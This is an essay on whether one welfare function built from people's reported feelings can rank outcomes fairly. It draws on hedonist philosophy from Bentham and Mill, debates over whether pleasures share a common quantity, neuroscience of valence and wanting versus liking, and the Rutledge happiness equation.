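# Can one measure of good and bad feeling fit all human experience, and whose experiences count?

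## What it means to build one objective from how people feel

A welfare function is a rule that turns the welfare of all the people counted into one number for ranking outcomes. Philosophers in the utilitarian tradition, who judge actions and laws by how much they add to everyone's happiness, have long wanted such a rule, and some economists and psychologists want one for judging policies. An old proposal is to base it on feelings. People can report that they feel better at some times than at others, and their reports look like numbers that could be added up. Combining many people's reports into a single number requires deciding what the reports measure, how to compare one person's with another's, and whose to include.

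A value function is a broader rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is, where goodness may depend on more than welfare. Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from data, instead of writing it down by hand. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) describes the manual approach as prone to misspecification. Most value learning work infers values from behaviour, as de Font-Reaulx (2025) notes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. Some proposals would start from feelings instead.

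### Affect, valence and arousal

Affect is felt emotion and mood, including pleasure and pain. In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, the psychologist James Russell (2003) calls its simplest part core affect and describes it as a point on a map with two axes. The horizontal axis is valence, or how good or bad the experience feels, and runs from agony through a neutral point to ecstasy. The vertical axis is arousal and runs from sleep through alertness to frenetic excitement. A serene person and an elated person both feel good and differ mainly in arousal.

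Core affect, on Russell's account, is not about anything. A woman who meets a bear in the woods feels bad and highly aroused, but her fear also includes a belief about the bear and an urge to run. A welfare function built from feelings usually keeps the valence and drops everything else, so that fear, grief and toothache all enter as negative numbers on one line. (Philosophers dispute whether pleasures, or pains, have enough in common for this.)

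The neutral point is the level at which an experience feels neither good nor bad. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, compare it with felt temperature. If someone puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a pail of somewhat warmer water, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. They treat the neutral feeling as constant, even though what produces it varies with the context, and therefore as a natural zero for a scale of pleasure and displeasure.

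### Three claims about feelings and welfare

Jeremy Bentham began *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by calling pain and pleasure mankind's two "sovereign masters". He tied both the "standard of right and wrong" and the "chain of causes and effects" to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hedonism* points out that this opening asserts two doctrines, one about what matters in ethics and one about what motivates people. A welfare function may also rest on a third, weaker claim, that feelings are a useful sign of how well someone is doing.

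The evidential claim is that how people feel is evidence of what is good for them. Feelings could be evidence of welfare without being welfare itself, just as a high temperature is evidence of an infection without being the infection. Someone who thinks welfare consists in getting what one wants can accept this claim, since people often feel good when they get what they want.

The constitutive claim is that welfare consists of feelings. This view, called hedonism about welfare, holds that a life goes well for a person exactly to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than displeasure. In a passage that the philosopher Wayne Sumner quotes in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Bentham held that pleasure is good in itself and, apart from immunity from pain, "the only good". *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), a primer from the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research group, explains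 that for a hedonist, pleasure is good for people whether or not they think it valuable. If it were good only because they wanted it, the view would be a kind of desire theory. The primer also distinguishes hedonism from egoism, which tells people to pursue only their own pleasure.

The causal claim is that feelings make people value things and choose them. This is a psychological claim, and it could be true even where the other two are false. For example, a gambler's excitement may be what makes him value the casino that is ruining him.

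If people reliably chose whatever would feel best, as a strong form of the causal claim holds, their choices would reveal their feelings and nobody would need to ask about them. Economists have used this kind of argument to set reported feelings aside. Kahneman and colleagues reject it. They distinguish "experienced utility", the pleasure or displeasure of an outcome, from "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters even though using one of them hurts.

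People with ordinary memories show a milder version of the same gap. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter let the water warm to 15°C. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, yet 69 percent chose to repeat the longer trial. Among the 21 people whose reported pain had clearly fallen towards the end, 17 chose it. In a repeat with 37 new people, 65 percent did. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people chose by comparing their memories of the trials, and that how long the pain lasted had almost no effect on those memories. They warn that the exact pattern may not extend beyond short episodes that people undergo passively. Still, the result shows that people's choices don't always reflect the total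 of what they felt.

The meaning of the final number depends on which claim a person accepts. On the constitutive claim, a correctly measured total of feeling is the total of welfare. On the evidential claim, it is an estimate of welfare that other evidence, such as facts about someone's health or aims, may overrule. The causal claim alone lets us predict what people will pursue but gives us no reason to bring it about. Kahneman and colleagues apply their analysis only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant criterion.

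### Bentham's calculus and Edgeworth's instrument

Bentham's calculus is the first detailed method for adding up pleasures and pains. The fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* lists four circumstances that make a pleasure or pain greater or less for one person: its intensity, duration, certainty, and propinquity, or nearness in time. Two more apply to the act that produces it. Fecundity is the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and purity is the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. The seventh, extent, is the number of people affected.

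The legislator starts with one person whom the act affects directly. He values each pleasure and pain that the act first produces in that person, then those that come later, and subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure. He repeats this for everyone affected and combines the results. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every moral judgment or vote. He thought that people should keep the procedure in mind, and that the more closely they followed it, the more exact their reasoning would be.

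The chapter gives no unit for intensity, and its example of land prices leaves intensity out. Bentham observed that the price of land depends on how long the buyer will have it, how certain possession is, and how soon it begins. Nobody calculates the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it. In *The theory of political economy* (1871), the economist William Stanley Jevons adopted Bentham's first four circumstances and treated pleasure as a quantity. An anonymous reviewer, quoted in *Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and Narens, 2019), asked what it could mean to say that a beefsteak and a glass of beer give pleasure in a ratio of five to four.

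In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can perceive. He treated all such increments as equal, reasoning that if someone preferred one to another, the preferred one would have to contain more pleasure and would therefore really be at least two increments. He admitted that this was not a proof, and compared it to the rule in probability that cases are treated as equally likely when we are equally undecided between them.

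Edgeworth next responded to Jevons, who accepted mathematical reasoning about a person's own pleasures but not comparisons between people. Edgeworth argued that both raise the same sort of difficulty, and proposed that a just perceivable increment of pleasure has the same value whoever feels it. To the objection that we only infer other people's increments, he answered that taking many measurements can make up for their roughness. This works for random error, but not if one person's reports are consistently higher than another's for the same feeling.

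Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument, the hedonimeter, that continually registers the height of a person's pleasure. Its reading fluctuates with the passions, steadies during intellectual work, and sometimes stays near zero for hours. Plotted over time, the readings form a curve, and the happiness between two times is the area between the curve and the zero line. A pure egoist would maximise that area over his own future, while a pure utilitarian would maximise the total for every sentient being through all time. Edgeworth also described people in between, who count a neighbour's pleasure as a fraction of their own, with the fraction shrinking as "social distance" grows.

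*Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) presents this as part of an attempt to make utilitarianism an exact science, based on evolutionary biology and psychophysics, the study of how sensation varies with its physical stimulus. Edgeworth argued that equal circumstances need not produce the greatest total happiness if some beings have a greater capacity for happiness than others.

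### The general form

Bentham's and Edgeworth's proposals, and many later ones, fit a single pattern:

W = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ (aᵢ + bᵢrᵢₜ)

Here W is the total used to rank an outcome, and rᵢₜ is person i's rating of how they feel at moment t. aᵢ and bᵢ convert that person's ratings to a scale shared with other people. The inner sum covers the moments that the theory includes, and wᵢ is the weight of person i. Bentham's intensity corresponds to r, his duration to the number of moments, and his extent to the number of people. Fecundity and purity need no separate symbols because the sum already includes later feelings. If outcomes are uncertain, each would also need a probability. The formula omits propinquity, so a pleasure next year counts as much as one today. Edgeworth regarded discounting later pleasures as a mark of imperfect intelligence.

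Kahneman and colleagues give three conditions for judging a stretch of experience that lead to adding up its moments, rather than taking the best one or the last. Attaching a neutral stretch leaves the total value unchanged. Improving any moment never lowers the total. Replacing one part of an experience with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. Together these conditions are equivalent to summing the ratings over time, possibly after rescaling them. The order of the feelings then makes no difference. A dinner that begins with dessert may be less enjoyable, but on this view the ratings of the separate courses already reflect that loss. Adding the ratings with no rescaling beyond a and b also requires assuming that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of feeling, so that going from 3 to 4 is the same improvement as going from 8 to 9.

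Each symbol covers a decision that the data do not make.

It is an open question whether r should be a report made in the moment or a memory, and the two can differ a good deal. Kahneman and colleagues describe colonoscopy patients who reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and afterwards rated the whole procedure. The later rating correlated at 0.67 with the average of discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments. It correlated at only 0.03 with duration, although the procedures varied widely in length around a mean of 23 minutes. A W built from memories will therefore largely leave out how long experiences lasted.

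Calibration means choosing a and b to convert one person's ratings to the common scale. The number a sets the zero point. If two outcomes involve the same people for the same number of moments, a adds the same amount to both and cannot change their ranking. It matters when one outcome lasts longer or includes more people. Suppose Ana's neutral point is 5 on a ten-point scale and she gives one rating an hour. With a = 0 and b = 1, every neutral hour adds 5 to W, so a long dull afternoon can score higher than a short delightful one. With a = −5, a neutral hour adds nothing. The number b sets the unit, which is how much each point on a person's scale adds to W. Where people's interests conflict, changing one person's b can reverse which outcome has the higher total, and on Skyrms and Narens's account of measurement, no fact determines which unit is right.

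A theory also needs a rule for which feelings count as fixed data, meaning those it must fit and may not explain away as errors. The rule might include every feeling, or it might exclude feelings that rest on a false belief or that someone has while drunk.

The weight w determines who has standing, meaning whose experiences count at all. Anyone with a weight of zero has none. John Stuart Mill attributed to Bentham the dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one." Guidi traces its history in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*. The dictum amounts to setting every w to 1, but it leaves open who "everybody" is. Doubling a person's w has the same effect as doubling both their a and their b, so someone who sees only the final ranking cannot tell which change produced it. Yet the reasons for the changes differ, because someone who raises b believes that each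 step on this person's scale stands for more feeling, while someone who raises w judges that the person's feelings matter more.

### The park and the festival

Suppose a town can pay for a quiet park or a festival, and its three residents, Ana, Ben and Chi, rate how each option would make them feel on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Park | Festival |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 |
| Chi | 3 | 8 |
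| Total | 16 | 18 |

The totals use the simplest settings. Each person rates each option once, everyone has a weight of 1, and the ratings are not converted (a = 0 and b = 1 for everyone). With these settings, the festival wins 18 to 16.

The park would win a vote, because Ana and Ben both prefer it. The festival has the higher total because Chi rates it five points above the park, while Ana rates it two points below and Ben one. So the result depends on treating a point on Chi's scale as the same amount of feeling as a point on Ana's or Ben's.

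## Whether all pleasures and pains share one quantity

Ana gave the park a 7 for its calm. Her 5 for the festival might cover good music, a few jokes and sore feet. Even before comparing her points with Chi's, we need to know whether calm, amusement and soreness are amounts of the same thing. If they are not, subtracting one of her ratings from the other makes no more sense than subtracting a weight from a length.

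### The heterogeneity problem

Philosophers call this doubt the heterogeneity problem. Applied to a warm bath, a joke and a finished proof, the argument runs as follows:

1. Adding up pleasures requires a quantity that every pleasure has in some amount.
2. Pleasures are experiences, so this quantity must be part of how they feel.
3. People who attend to the bath, the joke and the proof find no feeling that all three share.
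4. If there were such a feeling, people who looked for it would find it.
5. So there is no such quantity, and the sum has nothing to add.

Derek Parfit's examples of pleasures in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) include satisfying an intense thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. He thought that such experiences contain no "distinctive common quality".

The argument is consistent with people choosing between a bath and a joke, because a choice shows only which option someone ranks higher. A welfare function also requires a measure of how much higher.

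The argument relies heavily on introspection. *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural‐Kind Approach to Pleasure* (2023) criticises this and proposes treating pleasure as a natural kind, a category like gold whose members may share a nature that nobody can see by inspecting them. If that is right, the common quantity could exist even though people don't notice it through introspection, and psychologists or neuroscientists would have to find it.

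### A feeling, a tone or an attitude

Against this argument, Bramble (2013) holds in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure* that an experience is pleasant just because it contains a distinctive kind of feeling, the feeling of pleasure itself. He suggests that people overlook this feeling when they compare the pleasure of a bath with that of a proof because it is spread through the whole experience in bits too faint to pick out.

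On this answer, all pleasures and pains still share one quantity, but it is hard to measure. To rate her bath, Ana would have to estimate the total of many feelings that she can't detect one by one. If she instead reported how much she wanted the bath to continue, neither she nor anyone else could easily tell that she had done so. A critic can also ask how a feeling that nobody can single out differs from no feeling at all.

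Roger Crisp and Shelly Kagan agree that pleasures are alike in how they feel, but they don't treat this likeness as a separate component of the experience. Crisp treats feeling good as a general quality with particular forms, as red and blue are forms of colour. Kagan compares pleasantness to loudness. Nobody can hear loudness on its own, but listeners can say whether a violin or a drill is louder even though the two sound nothing alike. Philosophers call the corresponding quality of experiences hedonic tone. Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic tone and the heterogeneity of pleasure*, argues that critics dismissed it too quickly, because neither introspection nor science clearly shows that pleasures lack a shared felt quality.

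The comparison with loudness is weak because no procedure exists for matching the pleasure of a proof with that of a bath. Listeners can turn a drill down until it is as loud as a violin, and they roughly agree about where to stop. Without a similar procedure for pleasure, the claim that all pleasures have a pleasant tone may mean little more than that they are all pleasures.

If pleasures don't share a single hedonic tone, Labukt's fallback is to conclude that there are several. This is a reasonable view of pleasure but an awkward one for a welfare function, because each experience would need a separate number for each tone. To add those numbers, we'd need exchange rates between tones, for example between the tone of amusement and the tone of relief, and we couldn't get those rates from the experiences alone.

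Other philosophers look for the common element in the person's response. Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, writes that "there simply is no such feeling" as pleasure itself. He thinks very different sensations count as pleasures because the person is pleased to be having them. Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, instead holds that, roughly, a sensation is a pleasure if and only if the person wants to be feeling it. The bath and the joke then need not feel alike. The common quantity is the strength of the attitude, so Ana's 7 would mean that she quite strongly wants the feeling she is having.

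Many people think this gets the order of explanation wrong, since Ana seems to want the bath to continue because it is pleasant. Bramble (2020), in *Unknown pleasures*, also objects that people can have pleasures and pains they are entirely unaware of at the time. For example, someone may realise only when a fan switches off that its drone had been unpleasant for an hour. If she had no attitude to the drone during that hour, an attitude theory implies that it wasn't unpleasant then. Feldman and Heathwood have given very different replies, and Bramble argues that both fail.

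Attitude theorists also face a dilemma about whether the attitude has a feel of its own. If it doesn't, two people could have experiences that feel exactly the same to them, yet one could be in bliss and the other in agony because their attitudes differ. Guy Kahane calls this kind of case hedonic inversion. If the attitude always brings a characteristic feel, then all pleasures share a feeling, and the heterogeneity problem is no longer a reason to prefer attitude theories to feeling theories.

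A hedonist who accepts Heathwood's theory has a welfare function that adds up satisfied desires, though only desires about one's own present sensations. Someone who adopted hedonism to avoid making welfare depend on what people want would have to reconsider.

### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill accepted that only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable as ends, but in *Utilitarianism* (1861) he argued that a pleasure's value depends on its quality as well as its amount. He held that one pleasure is higher in quality than another if people who know both well would not give it up for any quantity of the other, even knowing that the pleasure they prefer brings more discontent. On this basis, he said that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

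In a simple sum, enough hours in a warm bath always outweigh finishing a proof. Suppose each hour adds a fixed amount b to the total and the proof adds P. However small b is, n hours are worth more than the proof once n is larger than P/b. The conditions that Kahneman and colleagues set out for adding moments have the same effect, because they make every identical hour count equally.

Someone who agrees with Mill could respond by counting each bath for less than the one before. If the first adds b, the next b/2, and the next b/4, the total never reaches 2b, so the proof is worth more than any number of baths whenever P is at least 2b. But then a later hour that feels just as good as the first adds less to the total, so W no longer depends only on how the hours feel. A defender of Mill could instead compare higher pleasures first and use lower ones only to break ties. If both kinds vary continuously,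 no single number can represent this ranking, and the welfare function has to give a pair of numbers.

Crisp's thought experiment shows why people are tempted to go this far. A soul waiting to be born can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster, whose only pleasure is a mild one, like floating drunk in a warm bath. Haydn lives for 77 years, but the oyster can live for as long as the soul likes. If we simply add up the pleasure, a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's, and many people cannot accept that.

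Bramble's theory most naturally implies that Haydn's life contains more of the feeling of pleasure per hour, but a long enough oyster life would still contain more in total. Anyone who still prefers Haydn's life must value something besides that feeling, such as achievement. Hedonic tone gives the same result if it works like loudness, since enough quiet sound adds up to any total. Labukt's view that there are several tones leaves room for Mill's position, because one tone could take priority over another, but that priority would be a further value judgment, not a feature of the tones themselves.

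Attitude theories seem better placed, since Mill's test also relies on people's preferences. But his judges compare two pleasures that they remember or imagine, while Heathwood's theory concerns what a person wants to be feeling at the time. An oyster drinker's desire for the next mouthful may be stronger than a composer's desire for the next hour of revision. A theory that measures pleasure by the strength of momentary desire would then count the mouthful as the greater pleasure, whatever the experienced judge says afterwards.

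### Whether pleasure and pain lie on one axis

Subtracting pain from pleasure, as Bentham's legislator does, assumes that a certain amount of one exactly cancels a certain amount of the other.

Bramble's theory needs an extra assumption to weigh pleasure against displeasure, because they are two separate feelings and nothing about either shows how much of one offsets a unit of the other. The comparison with loudness doesn't solve this, since loudness starts at silence and only increases. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen addresses the problem with a version of the tone view that he calls dimensionalism. On this view, pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary, with a point of indifference between them. Temperature is a closer comparison than loudness, since hot and cold are directions on one scale.

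Attitude theorists hold that pleasure corresponds to wanting a sensation and pain to wanting to be rid of it. These attitudes are opposites, but a person can have both at once, as when someone presses a bruise and both likes and dislikes the feeling.

Jeff Larsen, Peter McGraw and John Cacioppo looked for such mixtures in *Can people feel happy and sad at the same time?* (2001). People surveyed after watching *Life Is Beautiful*, a film that begins as a comedy and moves to a concentration camp, were more likely to report feeling both happy and sad than people surveyed before watching it. Students surveyed on graduation day were also more likely to report both feelings than students surveyed on an ordinary day.

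Defenders of a single axis can reply that the filmgoers were switching quickly between the two feelings, or were reporting what they thought about the film rather than what they felt. In later experiments, Larsen and McGraw had viewers press one button while they felt happy and another while they felt sad, and some viewers held both down during bittersweet scenes. This makes slow switching unlikely, but fast switching remains possible. Happiness and sadness are also about particular things, so a person could be happy about one thing and sad about another while feeling, overall, a single degree of good or bad.

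The difference matters for W. Suppose someone watching a sad and beautiful film rates her good feelings at 4 and her bad feelings at 4. If the two cancel, her hour counts the same as an hour with no good or bad feelings. A theory with separate numbers for good and bad can distinguish these hours, but it needs a weight λ on bad feeling to combine the numbers into one score. That score would be p − λn, where p is the amount of good feeling and n is the amount of bad feeling.

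Some evidence for two axes is weaker than it seems. Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals*, had 16 people rate 128 pictures on separate scales for good and bad feeling. The two ratings had an average correlation of −0.53. Even a single axis would not produce a correlation of −1, because people would give every pleasant picture the lowest score for bad feeling, however pleasant it was. If the pictures were spread evenly along one axis, the expected correlation would be −0.6.

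### How many numbers a feeling needs

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner argue that valence and arousal together leave out most of what people report. In *Self-report captures 27 distinct varieties of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), they collected reactions to 2,185 short videos from 853 people. Some participants described their feelings in their own words, others picked from a list of emotions, and others rated the videos on scales such as valence and arousal. Cowen and Keltner found that they needed 27 categories, including amusement, awe and nostalgia, to account for the reports. The categories predicted the scale ratings better than the scale ratings predicted the categories.

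This supports the third step of the heterogeneity argument, that pleasures feel very different from each other, but it doesn't show that they lack a common quantity. Foods all have a weight even though people need many words to describe them. Cowen and Keltner's finding that the categories predict valence ratings even suggests that each kind of emotion feels good or bad to a fairly consistent degree.

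*Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* reports a similar result. It mapped emotion categories using only people's ratings of them, without assuming that the axes were valence and arousal. The map still had happiness on one side and fear, sadness, anger and disgust on the other, and its shape resembled that of a map made from direct ratings of valence and arousal. The structure was broadly similar across participants. Varied emotions can therefore be sorted by valence, but a consistent order doesn't show that the steps between them are equal.

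### Valence as a representation of value

Carruthers (2018), in *Valence and Value*, approaches the problem through psychology. His case begins with what pains, moods, emotions and desires have in common. Each has a good or bad side, and this component seems to play the same part in all of them. When people imagine two options, they tend to choose the one that feels better overall. When an outcome feels better than expected, they come to value it more. A component with one job in so many states looks like a single psychological kind, even if the states feel very different in other ways. (The AI alignment writer Gordon Worley later drew on this account in a proposal for value learning.)

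Bramble and the tone theorists think valence is an intrinsic quality of experience. Carruthers prefers the view that valence represents value. On his view, a pleasant experience gives us the impression that something is good without our using the concept "good", just as we can glance at two flocks of birds and get the impression that one is larger without counting.

Carruthers (2023) argues in *On Valence* that valence represents adaptive value, meaning importance for survival and reproduction. On his account, the brain appraises the adaptive value of things such as food, injury and other people's approval, either innately or through learning, and valence carries the result to the processes that make decisions. Valence has this role because the information is useful, and on the theories of mental representation that Carruthers accepts, this is why it counts as representing adaptive value.

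A hedonist can accept that valence is one kind but deny that it represents value. On the hedonist's view, valence is value, so the pleasantness of an experience is itself the good thing, not a sign that something is good. The two views differ on a case that Carruthers mentions, in which people who expect a wine to taste good enjoy it more. If valence is value, the expectation has made the evening better, but if it represents value, the expectation has improved their impression of the wine without changing the wine, and that impression may now be wrong.

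So Carruthers's theory supplies a common quantity but weakens the reason for adding it up. Adding up valence would mean adding up the brain's estimates of what is adaptive, and something can help people reproduce without being good for them. Getting from his theory to hedonism would require a separate argument that having these impressions is what makes a life go well.

Other philosophers agree that valence is a single kind of thing but disagree about its content. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, argues that an unpleasant experience is a command to have less of it, and a pleasant one is a command to have more. Carruthers objects that people often can't look away from a terrible accident, even though the unpleasant experience would be a command to stop. He adds that the brain areas most involved in valence are not those that control action. Araya (2018), in *Against the “non-sensory”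 view of affective valence*, thinks that Carruthers's account has its own problems, whether or not competing theories succeed.

In *On Valence*, Carruthers also qualifies the idea of one quantity, saying that valence may be better described as a common scale than as a common currency. People can compare the size of good and bad feelings and trade one off against the other. But he denies that the two lie on a single dimension arranged around a midpoint, because largely separate brain networks process them. This is close to the p and n of the bittersweet film. It weakens the case for Moen's single dimension, though separate networks alone don't rule it out, since good and bad feelings could be processed separately and still combine into one net amount.

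### The search for a common currency in the brain

The idea of a neural common currency comes from economics. If people make consistent choices between apples, money and leisure, an economist can describe them as comparing the options on one scale. In *The root of all value* (2012), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher asked whether the brain contains such a scale. They combined data from 13 studies that used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Signals related to the value of different rewards overlapped in part of the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, above and behind the eyes.

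The subtitle of *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* raises the possibility that there is no common currency of value, but the paper accepts much of this evidence. It lists studies in which activity in these regions varied with the value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. In one study, activity in the back part of the region varied with the rate at which people exchanged money for a look at attractive faces.

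These findings concern choice, and the value they involve is closer to decision utility than to experienced utility. *Representations of Value in the Brain* defines this value as a combination of everything that makes a reward desirable, including how likely it is, how long it takes to arrive and how much effort it needs. For example, having to walk to a restaurant lowers the value of going there without making the food taste worse. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* argues for a single number that stands for how good or bad an option is to the person choosing. Someone could accept that argument and still doubt that the options produce a common feeling.

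Chikazoe and colleagues studied feelings more directly. After rating the pictures, their participants tasted sour, sweet, bitter, salty and tasteless liquids in the scanner and rated how good and how bad each one felt. The researchers then compared patterns of activity across many small volumes of brain tissue. Overall activity would not have distinguished good feelings from bad ones, because it rose with both in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex. If two experiences felt similarly good or bad, their patterns in this region should also be similar.

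This held both within each sense and between them. A picture and a taste that felt about equally good produced more similar patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex than a picture and a taste that differed in how good they felt. Patterns in a region further back that processes objects reflected valence for each sense separately but did not match across senses.

Chikazoe and colleagues then used other people's brain patterns to predict how good or bad a picture felt to a given person. The predictions were right 55.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was 54.2 percent when they used other people's responses to pictures to predict how tastes felt to a person, and 54.6 percent when they used responses to tastes to predict how pictures felt. By contrast, patterns in the object region identified which picture a person was looking at with 80.1 percent accuracy. The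 predictions of valence were better than chance and improved when the feelings were further apart, but they were much too rough to set one person's 7 equal to another's.

Other experiments partly support this. *Identifying Core Affect in Individuals from fMRI Responses* also classified one person's valence from other people's brain activity while they watched video clips with sound. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, had people choose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard. A program trained on the visual trials could predict value in the auditory trials, and vice versa. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* found value signals for both sights and sounds in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and for only one sense in parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. *Representations of modality-specific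 affective processing* (2014), however, found that brain patterns reflected valence within sight and within hearing but not across the two. Its participants were not judging how they felt, so a shared pattern may depend partly on making such judgments.

Pain is a harder test of a shared quantity, because a burn and a sad photograph have little in common. In *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015) trained a program to recognise negative emotion caused by pictures from people's brain activity. It distinguished strong from weak emotion with 93.5 percent accuracy but did not respond to physical pain. This shows that the brain activity behind one kind of bad feeling can be largely absent from another.

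The two can still overlap. In another experiment, researchers scanned 55 people while giving them painful heat, painful pressure, unpleasant sounds and unpleasant pictures, each at four levels of intensity. They trained five models together, one to predict ratings for all four kinds of stimulus from the scans and four to predict ratings for one kind each. When the common model was tested on people it had not been trained on, its predictions correlated with their ratings at an average of 0.66 for heat, 0.49 for pictures, 0.43 for pressure and 0.31 for sounds. The specific models worked for their own kind of stimulus and mostly failed for the others.

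The researchers also divided the variation in each person's ratings between the models. They attributed between 21 and 34 percent to the common model alone and between 23 and 34 percent to the specific model alone, and concluded that unpleasantness does not reduce to one dimension. These percentages are weak evidence. The models predicted each person's average rating at each intensity, so there were only four data points per person for each kind of stimulus. If the calculation used just those points, it would on average attribute about a third of the variation to each of two predictors made of random noise. The tests on new people are more informative. In those tests, the common model predicted ratings of all four kinds of stimulus, but it failed for recordings of crying and gunshots, which are unpleasant because of what they mean.

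The common model also did not respond to pleasant pictures. If it had tracked a single scale from bad to good, pleasant pictures should have pushed its response below zero. The researchers took this as evidence that good and bad feelings have separate systems. Chikazoe and colleagues, however, found patterns that placed good and bad at opposite ends of one continuum. Both results can be right, because a search for activity that predicts bad feeling and a comparison of patterns across all feelings may detect different populations of neurons in the same tissue. Neither method measures individual cells, and the first study tested good feelings mainly with pictures.

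### Wanting without liking

The 55 people in the scanner rated how much they wanted to avoid each stimulus in future, not how bad it felt. The two usually go together, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that the brain can separate the motivation to get a reward, which he calls "wanting", from the pleasure of having it, which he calls "liking".

Berridge's evidence comes largely from rats' facial reactions to tastes. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and human babies do much the same. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' forebrains. The rats stopped eating and had to be fed by tube to survive, but their facial reactions to sugar didn't change. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for a sweet reward but showed no more liking when they got it. Stimulating opioid receptors in certain small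 areas of the brain does increase the liking reactions.

A person with an addiction may want a drug more and more while enjoying it less. If a brain signal tracks wanting, adding up that signal would count this person's life as improving. The common currency used in making choices is especially prone to this mistake, because a choice shows what someone wanted enough to pursue.

The experiments count less against Heathwood's theory than one might expect. Berridge uses "wanting" for a drive to get something, often before it arrives, while Heathwood means wanting a sensation that one is already having. But a researcher who measures pleasure by how hard people or animals work for it cannot rely on that distinction. The experiments also depend on inferring feelings from facial reactions. These reactions are good evidence that the brain has registered the sugar as good, but they could occur without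 conscious pleasure.

### What a shared signal would show

The same gap between a signal and a feeling affects the human experiments. Carruthers himself thinks that unconscious states can have valence, which helps determine what comes to a person's attention. A shared code for valence could therefore exist without a shared felt quality, so finding such a code would not refute Parfit. It would make a shared quality more plausible, though, by showing that very different experiences have something in common that a feeling could reflect.

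The experiments also build in some of the comparison they seem to discover, because participants rate a burn and a photograph on the same scale. A program learns which brain activity goes with high ratings. Some of what it learns may reflect how people choose a rating. Even if all of it reflects feeling, the program has learned from the ratings, so it can't show that the steps on the scale are equal.

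Failing to find a shared signal would be just as inconclusive. Each measurement averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and cells that respond to good and bad events are mixed together in the monkey's orbitofrontal cortex, so averaging could obscure a real common code.

Loudness suggests a more direct test. Researchers could have people adjust a noise until it feels as bad as a sad film, and then adjust the heat of a probe until it feels as bad as that noise. If unpleasantness is one quantity, people who then match the heat directly to the film should choose roughly the same temperature.

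## How well one equation predicts what different people feel

Even if all of Ana's good and bad feelings are amounts of one quantity, a town choosing between a park and a festival has to know how each would make people feel before it pays for either. It can ask them, but people may misjudge things they haven't tried. A rule that predicted feelings from circumstances would supply the ratings for the welfare function without a survey. We can write such a rule as

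r = f(x, θ)

where r is the rating, x describes what happens to the person, f is the form of the rule, and θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that set how strongly each part of x counts.

If people share both f and θ, one set of numbers would predict everyone's feelings, and the town could study a few hundred people and apply the results to anybody. If people share f but each have their own θ, noise might lower everyone's mood in proportion to its volume, but lower Ana's more than Chi's. If they share neither, noise might bother Ana in proportion to its volume, bother Chi only when it wakes her, and cheer Ben up. It is easy to mistake evidence that people share f for evidence that they also share θ.

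### The happiness equation

The clearest attempt at a single equation is in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014). The researchers gave 26 people £20 each and scanned their brains while the participants made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, participants moved a slider between "very unhappy" and "very happy" to show how they felt at that moment.

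The average participant finished with £28.51. Average happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a change small enough to be chance, so people didn't simply feel better as they got richer. Rutledge and colleagues proposed that happiness depends on recent events and on how they compare with what the person expected:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over trials j, from the first to the current trial t. CR is the certain reward, EV is the gamble's expected value (its average payout), and RPE is the reward prediction error, which is the gamble's actual payout minus its expected value. EV and RPE are zero on trials where the person takes the certain reward, and CR is zero on trials where they gamble. The baseline w₀ is the person's mood apart from these events, and the other weights set how much each kind of event moves it. The forgetting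 factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older events count for less.

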